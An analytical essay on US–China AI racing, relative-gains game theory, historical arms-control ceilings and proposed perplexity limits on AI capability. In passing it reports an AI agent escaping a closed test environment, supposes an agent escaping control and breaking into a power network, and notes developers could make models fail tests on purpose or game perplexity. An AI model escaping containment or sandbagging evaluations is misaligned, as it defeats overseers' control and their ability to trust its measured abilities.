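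Followers also have to be able to reach the flat part of the curve. In the first table's formula, a leader with an AI intelligence of 90 gains only about 5 points of power by doubling it, so it might be content to stop. A follower stuck at an intelligence of 10 for lack of chips would have a power of 50 against the leader's 90. It would have good reason to keep trying to catch up, and the leader might keep improving its AI in response. Matching the leader's AI might not be enough either. If the leader had twice as many factories and its power levelled off at 200 instead of 100, the follower could have all the AI it could use and still be half as strong, so the competition would move to factories.

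Governments would also have to see that returns had flattened. McNamara could estimate how the damage from extra warheads levelled off because he knew where Soviet people and industry were. No one has made a comparable estimate for AI, which has no agreed unit of measurement. A government could test its newest model against the previous one in war games with equal forces. If the newer model won only 51 per cent of the games, the government would have some evidence that it was close to a ceiling. But its rival would not see the result, and might suspect a trick if the government published it.

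A government that saw its military returns from AI flatten might still keep investing, because the next model could bring a sudden gain. If it put the chance of a decisive weapon at 5 per cent and the loss from being second at $1 trillion, it could justify spending up to $50 billion to avoid that loss.

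## Relative gains and cooperation on AI

Two governments that would each spend $50 billion to avoid coming second could both save the money by agreeing not to race. But either government may also care about relative gains, meaning how much it gains from a deal compared with the other party. If so, it may reject an agreement that would make it richer or safer because its rival would benefit even more.

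### Grieco's formula

The political scientist Joseph Grieco brought this worry into game theory in 1988. Other scholars thought states failed to cooperate mainly because they feared cheating. Grieco replied that a state could trust its partner to keep a bargain and still refuse it. No world government protects states from each other, so a partner that gains more today may use its extra strength as an enemy later. He expressed the value of a deal to a state as

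U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's, and k measures how sensitive the state is to the gap between them. Having no deal is worth zero.

Suppose a deal would bring the first state a gain of 4 and its partner a gain of 6. If k is 1, the deal is worth 4 − (1 × 2) = 2 to the first state, which accepts. If k is 3, the deal is worth 4 − (3 × 2) = −2, and the state refuses, giving up a gain of 4. If k is 2, the deal is worth 0. Grieco expected k to be lower between old allies than between adversaries, and lower for trade than for security, but never zero.

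A small side payment could make the deal acceptable to the first state. If the partner hands over 0.3 of its gain, the first state gets 4.3 and the partner 5.7. With k at 3, the deal is now worth 0.1 to the first state. The payment is effective because it both raises that state's gain and narrows the gap. However, both sides must be able to measure what they are dividing. They can do this with tariffs, but nobody knows the military value of a new training method.

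### When the gap matters

Duncan Snidal replied to Grieco in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991). He accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but showed that the effect is much weaker with more than two. Suppose the state with a k of 3 has two equal rivals and makes the deal with one of them. The state gains 4, its partner gains 6 and the outsider gains nothing. The state falls behind its partner but pulls ahead of the outsider. Its rivals gain 3 on average, so the deal is worth 4 − 3(3 − 4) = 7 to the state.

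This is less reassuring for AI, because the United States and China worry about each other far more than about anyone else. If the partner accounts for 90 per cent of the state's concern and the outsider for 10 per cent, the deal is worth −0.2 to the state, which again refuses it.

A research proposal listed by CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, disputes Snidal's result for public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contribute. The problem could arise if, for example, one state spends 2 on safety research that is worth 3 to every state. That state gains 1 and each of the others gains 3, however many there are, so it will refuse to pay if k is above 0.5.

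In Robert Powell's 1991 model, states want only their own absolute gains, and a partner's larger gain threatens them only if the partner could profitably use force to exploit it. Suppose two states each hold half of a territory worth 100, and a war would do 20 worth of damage to each. If a deal raises one state's chance of winning the whole territory from 50 to 55 per cent, that state can expect 35 from a war and 50 from peace. It has no reason to attack, so its partner can safely ignore the other's larger gain. If the damage were only 3, the stronger state could expect 52 from fighting, and the same deal would be dangerous. By this reasoning, nuclear weapons should make cooperation easier as long as AI does not undermine them.

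John Matthews added in 1996 that relative gains matter most when today's gains make it easier to gain more tomorrow. In the deal that brings gains of 4 and 6, the gap of 2 would reach about 5.2 after ten years if it grew by 10 per cent a year. A state with a k of 1 would accept the deal if it subtracted only the present gap from its gain of 4, but would refuse if it subtracted the future gap.

### Easy and hard subjects for agreement

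On these arguments, the United States and China should find it easiest to cooperate where they benefit about equally and neither can turn the result into a growing military advantage. For example, if an AI agent built by a Chinese company escaped its operators' control and broke into an American power company's network, both governments would want to establish quickly that this was not an attack. Both also have reason to stop terrorists from using AI to make a virus, which could spread to either country.

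Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply similar reasoning to loss of control. No state benefits if its rival builds a superintelligence that escapes human control, so each has a reason to share solutions. They cite a Cold War precedent, when the United States decided to share information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

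Cooperation should be hardest on computing power and research on the most advanced models. China has fewer advanced chips, so it would probably gain more from free trade in them, and it could use them to train better models. Whichever side was behind would also gain more from pooling research.

| Subject | Expected difficulty | What the governments had announced by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
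| Accidents | Low | A channel for reporting incidents |
| Terrorism | Low | Talks on shared risks, but no specific measure |
| Loss of control | Low | Plans to exchange methods of testing models, and human involvement in major military operations |
| Computing power | High | No joint limits, and tighter American controls on chips |
| Frontier research | High | No joint research and no commitment to slow down |

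Rivals may find it difficult to cooperate on some safety work. A method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army, and explaining how a model failed a test may reveal what the model can do.

### The record of American and Chinese talks

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed on a new round of AI safety talks at the Beijing summit in May 2026. Former American officials supported the talks partly because they could reveal China's advances and vulnerabilities, so even talks about safety can produce relative gains.

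Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two sides held an AI dialogue in September during trade negotiations in the United States. Combining the subjects could make side payments easier, since negotiators could offer a tariff cut to compensate for an uneven AI agreement. It could also allow a trade dispute to interrupt the safety talks.

Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up the incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese announcement still called it AI.

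On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share their best methods of testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that in September Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. The two countries had also reached an agreement on human involvement in military operations at the Shenzhen summit that month, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained how it would work. Trump and Xi expect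 to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The agreements fit the prediction, but they are weak evidence for it. Governments tend to start with agreements that require few concessions, whether or not they care about relative gains, and neither country has yet had to give up much. The lack of a specific measure against terrorism also shows that a common interest doesn't automatically produce a deal.

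Trade in chips is a better test, because both sides are turning down immediate gains. Washington refuses to let American companies sell their best chips to China, although they could earn more if it did. China can buy the less advanced H200, but AsiaOne reports that Bessent told CNBC it had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own chip industry. Bessent was giving an American view of China's motives, but if he is right, China is accepting slower progress now to depend less on its rival later. Matthews's argument would explain both choices.

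### Is racing rational?

People who favour racing think cooperation is too risky if the rival will build AGI anyway. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a lead would also help with safety, because the leader could give up part of it to work more carefully. A country that was 12 months ahead could pause for six months and still finish first. It could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

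Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the case for racing in *Against racing to AGI*. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. They then change the payoffs in three steps. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other's are the same.

| Assumption added at each step | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
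|---|---|---|---|---|
| The starting case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race makes catastrophe more likely | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings extra benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first change reflects five kinds of catastrophe: a takeover by AI that does not share human goals, misuse by whoever controls AGI, preventive war, a series of disruptions that overwhelms society, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Research on aligning AI with human intentions directly addresses only the takeover. If each catastrophe independently had a 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be 23 per cent, and eliminating the takeover risk would lower it only to 19 per cent. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next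 replaces it.

The second change reflects doubts about how large a lead has to be. A state might be able to dominate a rival whose AI was fifteen generations behind, but not one whose AI was only one generation behind. The trailing state could also steal the leader's models or sabotage its work.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy after this second change, but this is only barely true. In the third row, a state does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but it still does better by racing if its rival races, so a cautious government would race.

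Only the benefits of cooperation change this. In the last row, each state does best by holding back if it expects the other to do the same. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will. If holding back alone were worth −5 instead of 0, that chance would have to be above three in four. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on the exact numbers, but the comparison shows that the worse it would be to fall behind, the more confident a state must be that its rival will hold back.

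Grieco's formula can turn even the last row back into a prisoner's dilemma. If both states hold back, each gains 5 and there is no gap. A state that races alone gains 3 while its rival gains nothing, so its utility is 3 + 3k, which is above 5 if k is more than two-thirds. A moderate concern with relative gains could therefore prevent cooperation even where the payoffs alone seem to make it the better choice. Powell's argument is a reason for caution, though, because if the payoff of 0 for holding back alone already includes the danger of being dominated, the formula counts that danger twice.

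### Shared risks and uncertain leads

Rendall and colleagues write that a country that races could lose, provoke a war or lose control of its own AI. The first two dangers existed in earlier arms races, but the third is new. It also makes winning less likely to keep a country safe, because a superintelligence that escaped human control could destroy the country that built it along with everyone else.

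They find several gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking China to attack first. It would then have to pressure China into accepting its rules, or disarm it without unacceptable losses. It would also have to want to use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, but an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home.

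More participants may reduce the concern with relative gains, as Snidal showed, but they also make it more likely that somebody will be careless. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. If each had a 99 per cent chance of avoiding a catastrophic mistake, the chance that all of them would avoid one would be 48 per cent. The survey probably overstates this problem today, since few organisations can afford to train the most advanced models.

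In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, the technologist Eric Drexler argues instead that no state can be justifiably confident of winning. New algorithms may remove the advantage of having more chips, weapons often perform unexpectedly in real wars, and a state can't know what its rival has secretly discovered or stolen. Becoming certain of victory could be even more dangerous, because the losing side might foresee its defeat. Drexler suggests that a desperate nuclear power might explode a weapon high above its rival's coast to destroy the electronics in data centres without directly killing anyone, and gamble that the rival would not respond by attacking cities.

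He recommends starting with steps that require states to give up little, such as joint work on verification, safety standards and defensive technology. States could continue to compete for now and move towards cooperation later, once AI made it easier to check agreements and produce defensive weapons.

Drexler is right that uncertainty about who will win is a good reason not to stake a country's future on victory, but that uncertainty can also encourage racing. A government that is unsure of winning can't rule out a rival's victory, so it may keep investing as insurance. Drexler's plan allows for this, since it doesn't ask states to give up their current positions before they cooperate.

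The case against racing is weakest if the rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do in that case, but they argue that no rival is certain to race and that restraint makes a rival less likely to do so. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not obviously behave as if it were racing to superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could provoke one. But China's public behaviour is limited evidence of what it would do if it came close to AGI. Like the Soviet Union in the missile race, China is behind, so it might keep building even if the United States held back.

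A state can therefore rationally seek a modest lead as insurance. Giving up safety for speed is much harder to justify, because a catastrophe could destroy whatever the lead was meant to protect. But the two policies may look alike to a rival, so a state that only wants insurance has a reason to let others check what it is doing.

### Ahead and worse off

In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz separates several claims that advocates of racing often combine. Even if it were possible to build AI that gives one state a decisive advantage, and good for the United States to have it, the United States might not be able to build it soon enough, and racing might not be its best option once other countries had reacted. Finishing ahead of China is not enough to justify a race, because both countries could end up worse off than they started.

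Suppose a race reduces American security from 60 to 45 and Chinese security from 50 to 20. The American lead has grown from 10 to 25, but the United States has lost a quarter of its security. In Grieco's formula, V is −15 and W is −30, so a government with a k of 3 would value the result at +30. That would be right only if the larger lead protected the country from something worse than the loss of security, but the figure of 45 should already include that protection.

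## Equal ceilings and ratios in arms agreements

Two governments that both expect to lose from an arms race can agree to limit how much each may have. Even when the value of a capability depends on how much the other side has, a treaty can make a fixed level sufficient, because each side needs less if the other also stops. In the earlier drone example, doubling both sides' 100 squadrons changed only the cost, so a treaty limit of 100 each would save that money. Limits of 100 squadrons for one state and 60 for the other would also save money, but the weaker state would be agreeing to stay behind and leave the stronger one with a 62.5 per cent chance of winning.

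Negotiators have tried unequal ratios, unequal freezes and equal ceilings.

| Agreement | What it counted | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers | 525,000 each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan |
| SALT I, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | About 1,710 for the United States, 2,358 for the Soviet Union |
| Vladivostok accord, 1974 | Long-range missiles and bombers | 2,400 each, of which 1,320 could have multiple warheads (MIRVs) |
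| SALT II, 1979 | Long-range missiles and bombers | 2,400 each, falling to 2,250 |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed warheads, and deployed missiles and bombers | 1,550 warheads and 700 missiles and bombers each |

### The 5:5:3 ratio

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning battleships they could hardly afford. The Washington treaty stopped nearly all new construction for ten years and fixed the three fleets at a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy accepted 175,000 tons each.

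Japan's naval planners had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage, not 60. They believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific had to be about 50 per cent stronger than the defender. With Japan at 70 per cent, the American fleet would have been 43 per cent larger than the Japanese one, but at 60 per cent it was 67 per cent larger. Japan gave way partly because the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases on most of their western Pacific islands, which made it harder for either navy to fight near Japan. American codebreakers had also read the telegrams telling the Japanese delegates how much they could concede.

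The ratio was close to the existing balance, which made it easier to agree on, but many Japanese officers saw it as a humiliation. In 1934 Japan demanded equal limits, failed to get them and gave notice that it would leave the treaty, which ended in 1936.

The treaty also moved the competition into cruisers. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but set no limit on how many a country could build, and navies soon treated the maximum size as the standard. The US Congress authorised eight of these cruisers in 1924 and fifteen more in 1929. In 1930 another treaty capped cruisers with eight-inch guns, so navies built more with six-inch guns. Japan designed its Mogami class with fifteen six-inch guns and later replaced them with ten eight-inch ones. Still, a cruiser cost far less than a battleship, so the three countries probably saved money even though they went on competing.

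### Why equality became necessary

SALT I froze each side's missile launchers for five years at roughly the number it had built or was building. This left the Soviet Union with 38 per cent more launchers than the United States. President Nixon could accept this because the agreement did not count bombers or warheads. The United States had about three times as many bombers, and it had more warheads because of MIRVs. It also had no plans to add launchers during those five years, whereas the Soviet Union was adding them quickly.

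Senator Henry Jackson objected to the unequal totals. In September 1972 Congress adopted his amendment, which asked the president to make sure that no future treaty set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union.

The difference in launchers hardly mattered by the standard of strategic sufficiency, since either side could destroy the other with a fraction of its force. But this argument did not help to defend the agreement, because a senator could ask why the Soviet Union should be allowed more launchers if the extra ones were useless. The answer involved bombers, MIRVs and construction schedules, which were harder to explain than two totals. Such objections matter because a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Equal ceilings are also easier to negotiate in one respect, because any other ratio needs a justification that the other side can dispute.

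At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on equal totals by setting the limits high. The United States was already planning to put MIRVs on 550 Minuteman and 496 Poseidon missiles, so the limit of 1,320 missiles with MIRVs left room for 274 more. Neither leader wanted to scrap new weapons, and the easiest equal number to agree on was one that allowed for both countries' plans. SALT II lowered the total slightly. The Senate never approved the treaty, but both countries broadly kept to it until 1986.

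The freeze on launchers also left the number of warheads unlimited. Replacing 550 single-warhead Minuteman missiles with three-warhead ones added 1,100 warheads without adding a launcher. The United States had begun doing this before SALT I, so the agreement did not cause the growth in warheads, but it made warheads the obvious way to keep competing.

### Protecting vulnerability

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed on the same day as SALT I, had more to do with sufficiency. It banned nationwide missile defences and allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site per side. If 500 warheads survive a first strike and the attacker has 100 perfect interceptors, 400 warheads still arrive, which meets McNamara's standard. Against 1,000 perfect interceptors, 1,400 warheads would have to survive to meet it. The treaty kept the number of warheads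 needed for retaliation from rising, so each government could accept a ceiling on its missiles without fearing that the ceiling would soon be too low.

After the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, it and Russia both went on reducing their deployed warheads. This suggests that limits on missile defences are not always necessary for reductions, at least while the defences are small. But New START did not cover all the new weapons that Russia designed to avoid interceptors.

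New START had the most detailed verification of the agreements in the table. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, and the two exchanged data on individual missiles and bombers. Its warhead total still depended on a convention that counted each bomber as one warhead, although a B-52 can carry up to 20 cruise missiles.

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023 but promised to respect its limits. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to them for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a formal agreement to keep the limits. Neither country now has to limit its long-range forces or tell the other what it has deployed. The United States could roughly double the 400 warheads on its land-based missiles by adding warheads from storage, without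 building new missiles.

Trump's wish to include China in a new treaty raises the same problem that naval negotiators faced in 1922. A ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads for each country would let China deploy two and a half times as many warheads as it now has in total. If the treaty instead set a ratio based on present forces, Beijing would have to accept permanent inferiority, as Tokyo did in 1922.

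### What a ceiling needs

These agreements suggest four conditions for a workable ceiling. The first is a unit that both sides can count. Battleships and missile silos were good units because they were large and took years to build. Warheads were harder to count because satellite images could not show how many were inside a missile. SALT II therefore counted every missile of a type tested with MIRVs as if it carried them.

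The unit an agreement counts also has to be closely linked to military power. Launchers were a reasonable measure when each missile carried one warhead, but a poor one once some missiles carried ten. If a country can replace the limited item with one the agreement doesn't cover, the ceiling mostly changes what the country buys.

Verification has to reveal a violation early enough for the other side to respond. If a country needs three years to build a battleship and its rival can detect the work within one, the rival has two years to react. If the country can exceed the limit in a month, an annual inspection is almost useless. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them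 apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. AI has no equivalent physical measurement that experts on both sides would accept.

Finally, the technology has to change slowly enough for the limit to remain useful. SALT II took nearly seven years to negotiate, and a comparable negotiation on AI could outlast many generations of models.

### Possible units for AI

| Unit | Can both sides count it? | Is it linked to military power? | Can a rival check it? | Would the limit stay useful? |
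|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, if they adjust for performance | Loosely | Large sites yes, smuggled or rented chips with difficulty | Only with regular revision |
| Training computation | Yes, with good records | Loosely | Only with access to those records | Less each year as algorithms improve |
| Benchmark scores | Yes | Poorly | A developer can make a model fail on purpose | No, because tests become obsolete |
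| Deployed systems | Drones yes, copies of software hardly | Closely for some weapons | Military and civilian systems can look alike | A software update can change a system overnight |

Chips are the closest AI equivalent to battleships, because large numbers of them need buildings and power supplies that satellites can see. But even if both countries agreed on a count, they would still have to decide how many chips each could have. On the 2025 estimate given earlier, the ratio of American to Chinese AI supercomputer performance was 5:1, far more unequal than 5:3. An equal ceiling at the American level would let China expand fivefold, while one at the Chinese level would require the United States to give up four-fifths of its capacity, most of which belongs to private companies.

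Governments have already written rules based on training computation, the total number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and a 2023 order by President Biden, which Trump later revoked, required developers to report training above 10²⁶. Neither rule capped the amount of computation a developer could use. The Inner Mongolia data centre described earlier, with the power of 81,000 H100s, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks if its chips ran at 40 per cent of their maximum speed. An outsider could see the building but would not know whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions.

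Miles Brundage has long argued for better accounting of computing power. In 2020 he and many co-authors recommended that a laboratory measure one project's use of computing power in detail and report what it learned. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he calls for common standards, verification and incentives. An inspector could compare the work a country's chips could have done in a year with the work its companies declared, much as nuclear inspectors look for missing uranium. The accounts would have to be very accurate. If a country had a million H100s running at 40 per cent of maximum speed, and inspectors could account for 95 per cent of their working time, the missing 5 per cent would be enough for six training runs of 10²⁶ operations a year.

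A fixed limit on computation also weakens as algorithms improve. If developers halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a limit of 10²⁶ operations will allow abilities that once needed 8 × 10²⁶ operations.

Benchmark scores measure ability more directly, but a ceiling would reverse companies' current incentive to score high as they neared the limit. A company could then train its model to give wrong answers during the test. A general score is also weak evidence of whether a model can guide a drone through jamming.

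Limits on deployed weapons would be more closely linked to fighting power, and a treaty could count large armed drones as earlier treaties counted bombers. But better software may make the same drone much more dangerous, and a company can copy that software onto thousands of machines in a day.

### Vaynman and Volpe's AI cartel

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the book by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control for two reasons. Civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart, so a state can hide one behind the other. AI is also deeply embedded in the economy and the armed forces, so an inspection thorough enough to find cheating would expose secrets unrelated to the treaty. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks, but one with access to a leading model's code, training data and military uses might learn how to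 defeat the systems that rely on it.

They expect AI to make other weapons harder to identify too. A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life-support systems, so a cargo ship converted into one could still pass for an ordinary cargo ship. A farm's drones might need only new software to scout for an army.

Vaynman and Volpe therefore want governments to stop trying to limit AI itself and instead keep its military uses recognisable. Their historical example is the long-range rocket. In the early 1960s the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space launchers in much the same way, but they later moved the missiles into remote, hardened silos while space launchers stayed above ground. They did this for military and commercial reasons, but as a result outsiders could tell the two apart. Military AI could similarly run on separate networks and distinct hardware, or carry a technical watermark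 that inspectors could check.

They propose that an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies set these standards. Companies might join because governments would pay more for approved systems, help cover compliance costs and exclude outsiders from valuable markets.

The cartel would make it easier to count what a later limit covers, but it would not create a sufficiency point, because two armies could label all their AI correctly and still race to improve it. A harder problem is that a state with something to hide benefits from ambiguity, and militaries already use commercial models in targeting. The case against inspection is stronger for models than for chips, since an inspector can count chips without learning what a model contains. Counting chips would leave out algorithms, but the two superpowers once began by counting launchers because they could see them.

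### OpenAI's proposal for evolving limits

The most specific recent proposal for a ceiling on AI capability came from a company, OpenAI. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They say OpenAI hurt its competitive position in September when it paused work on its most capable models after an agent escaped from a closed test environment.

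Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that much of the progress in AI comes from better prediction of this kind. As OpenAI's chief scientist, he published the company's scores even though they help competitors judge its position.

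Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree not to cross a first limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example by finding a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. This ceiling would depend on safety research, whereas McNamara's depended on estimated damage. It would reflect the amount of AI that people can control, which may be more or less than a government thinks it needs against a rival.

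### Problems with perplexity

The number depends on how a developer divides text into tokens, which may be words or parts of words. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 70 on the logarithmic scale. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens, its average error per token is 0.70. If the other uses 140 tokens, its average is 0.50, and it appears to have passed Pachocki's window by a wide margin. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit. Measuring error per character would solve this problem, but the companies would also have to agree on the test passages.

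A model can get a better perplexity score than another while answering fewer questions correctly, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gets nine right and gives each of its answers a probability of 99.9 per cent. The second gets eight right and gives each a probability of 80 per cent. The second has the better (lower) perplexity, about 1.65 against 2.0, because the measure heavily penalises the first model's one very confident mistake.

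The largest gap is training after the first stage. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes models capable, that developers could game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from rewards for things such as solving problems and writing code. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same score for predicting text but scored 127 and 149 for general capability.

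History also supports Kaplan's objection. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's curve shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A ceiling set in 2023 just below GPT-4's perplexity would have permitted nearly all of the company's progress until late 2025. Perplexity has improved rapidly since then, so a ceiling would restrict more now.

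In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov estimates that open-weight models at a fixed perplexity improved about 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If this also applied to the leading companies, two years under a perplexity limit would produce about as much progress as one year without it. The real slowdown could be smaller, because companies would move their researchers and chips to the later stages of training, much as states turned to cruisers and MIRVs under earlier arms agreements. Halving the speed of progress would still be useful if safety researchers were short of time.

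A limit on pre-training perplexity might be easier to cheat on than a limit on battleships. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They think a perplexity limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing development, and would use it alongside other measures.

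Anthropic has suggested some of these. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of Anthropic's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its internal risk teams have. Such access could work between American companies, but the American and Chinese governments would be much more reluctant to admit each other's inspectors.

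### Who would give up a lead

Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Arms negotiators spend most of their time on those terms. The proposal also has the same political difficulty as an equal ceiling on chips. If American companies stopped at a shared limit for a year and Chinese companies were six months behind, the Chinese companies would reach the limit halfway through the year and erase the American lead.

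The superpowers could accept equal nuclear ceilings partly because neither lost its ability to retaliate when the other caught up. If a lead in AI matters as much as American officials believe, equal limits would require the leader to give up a real advantage, while a ratio would require the follower to accept the kind of lower limit that Japan rejected in 1934. A shared limit is easier to defend if both governments think that exceeding it would endanger them both, whichever did so first.

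Even then, a pause might postpone competition. In Lorica's account, one worry Kaplan raises in reply is that companies would use the time to find better training methods. Those methods would be ready as soon as the limit ended, like the warheads that both superpowers kept in storage under New START.
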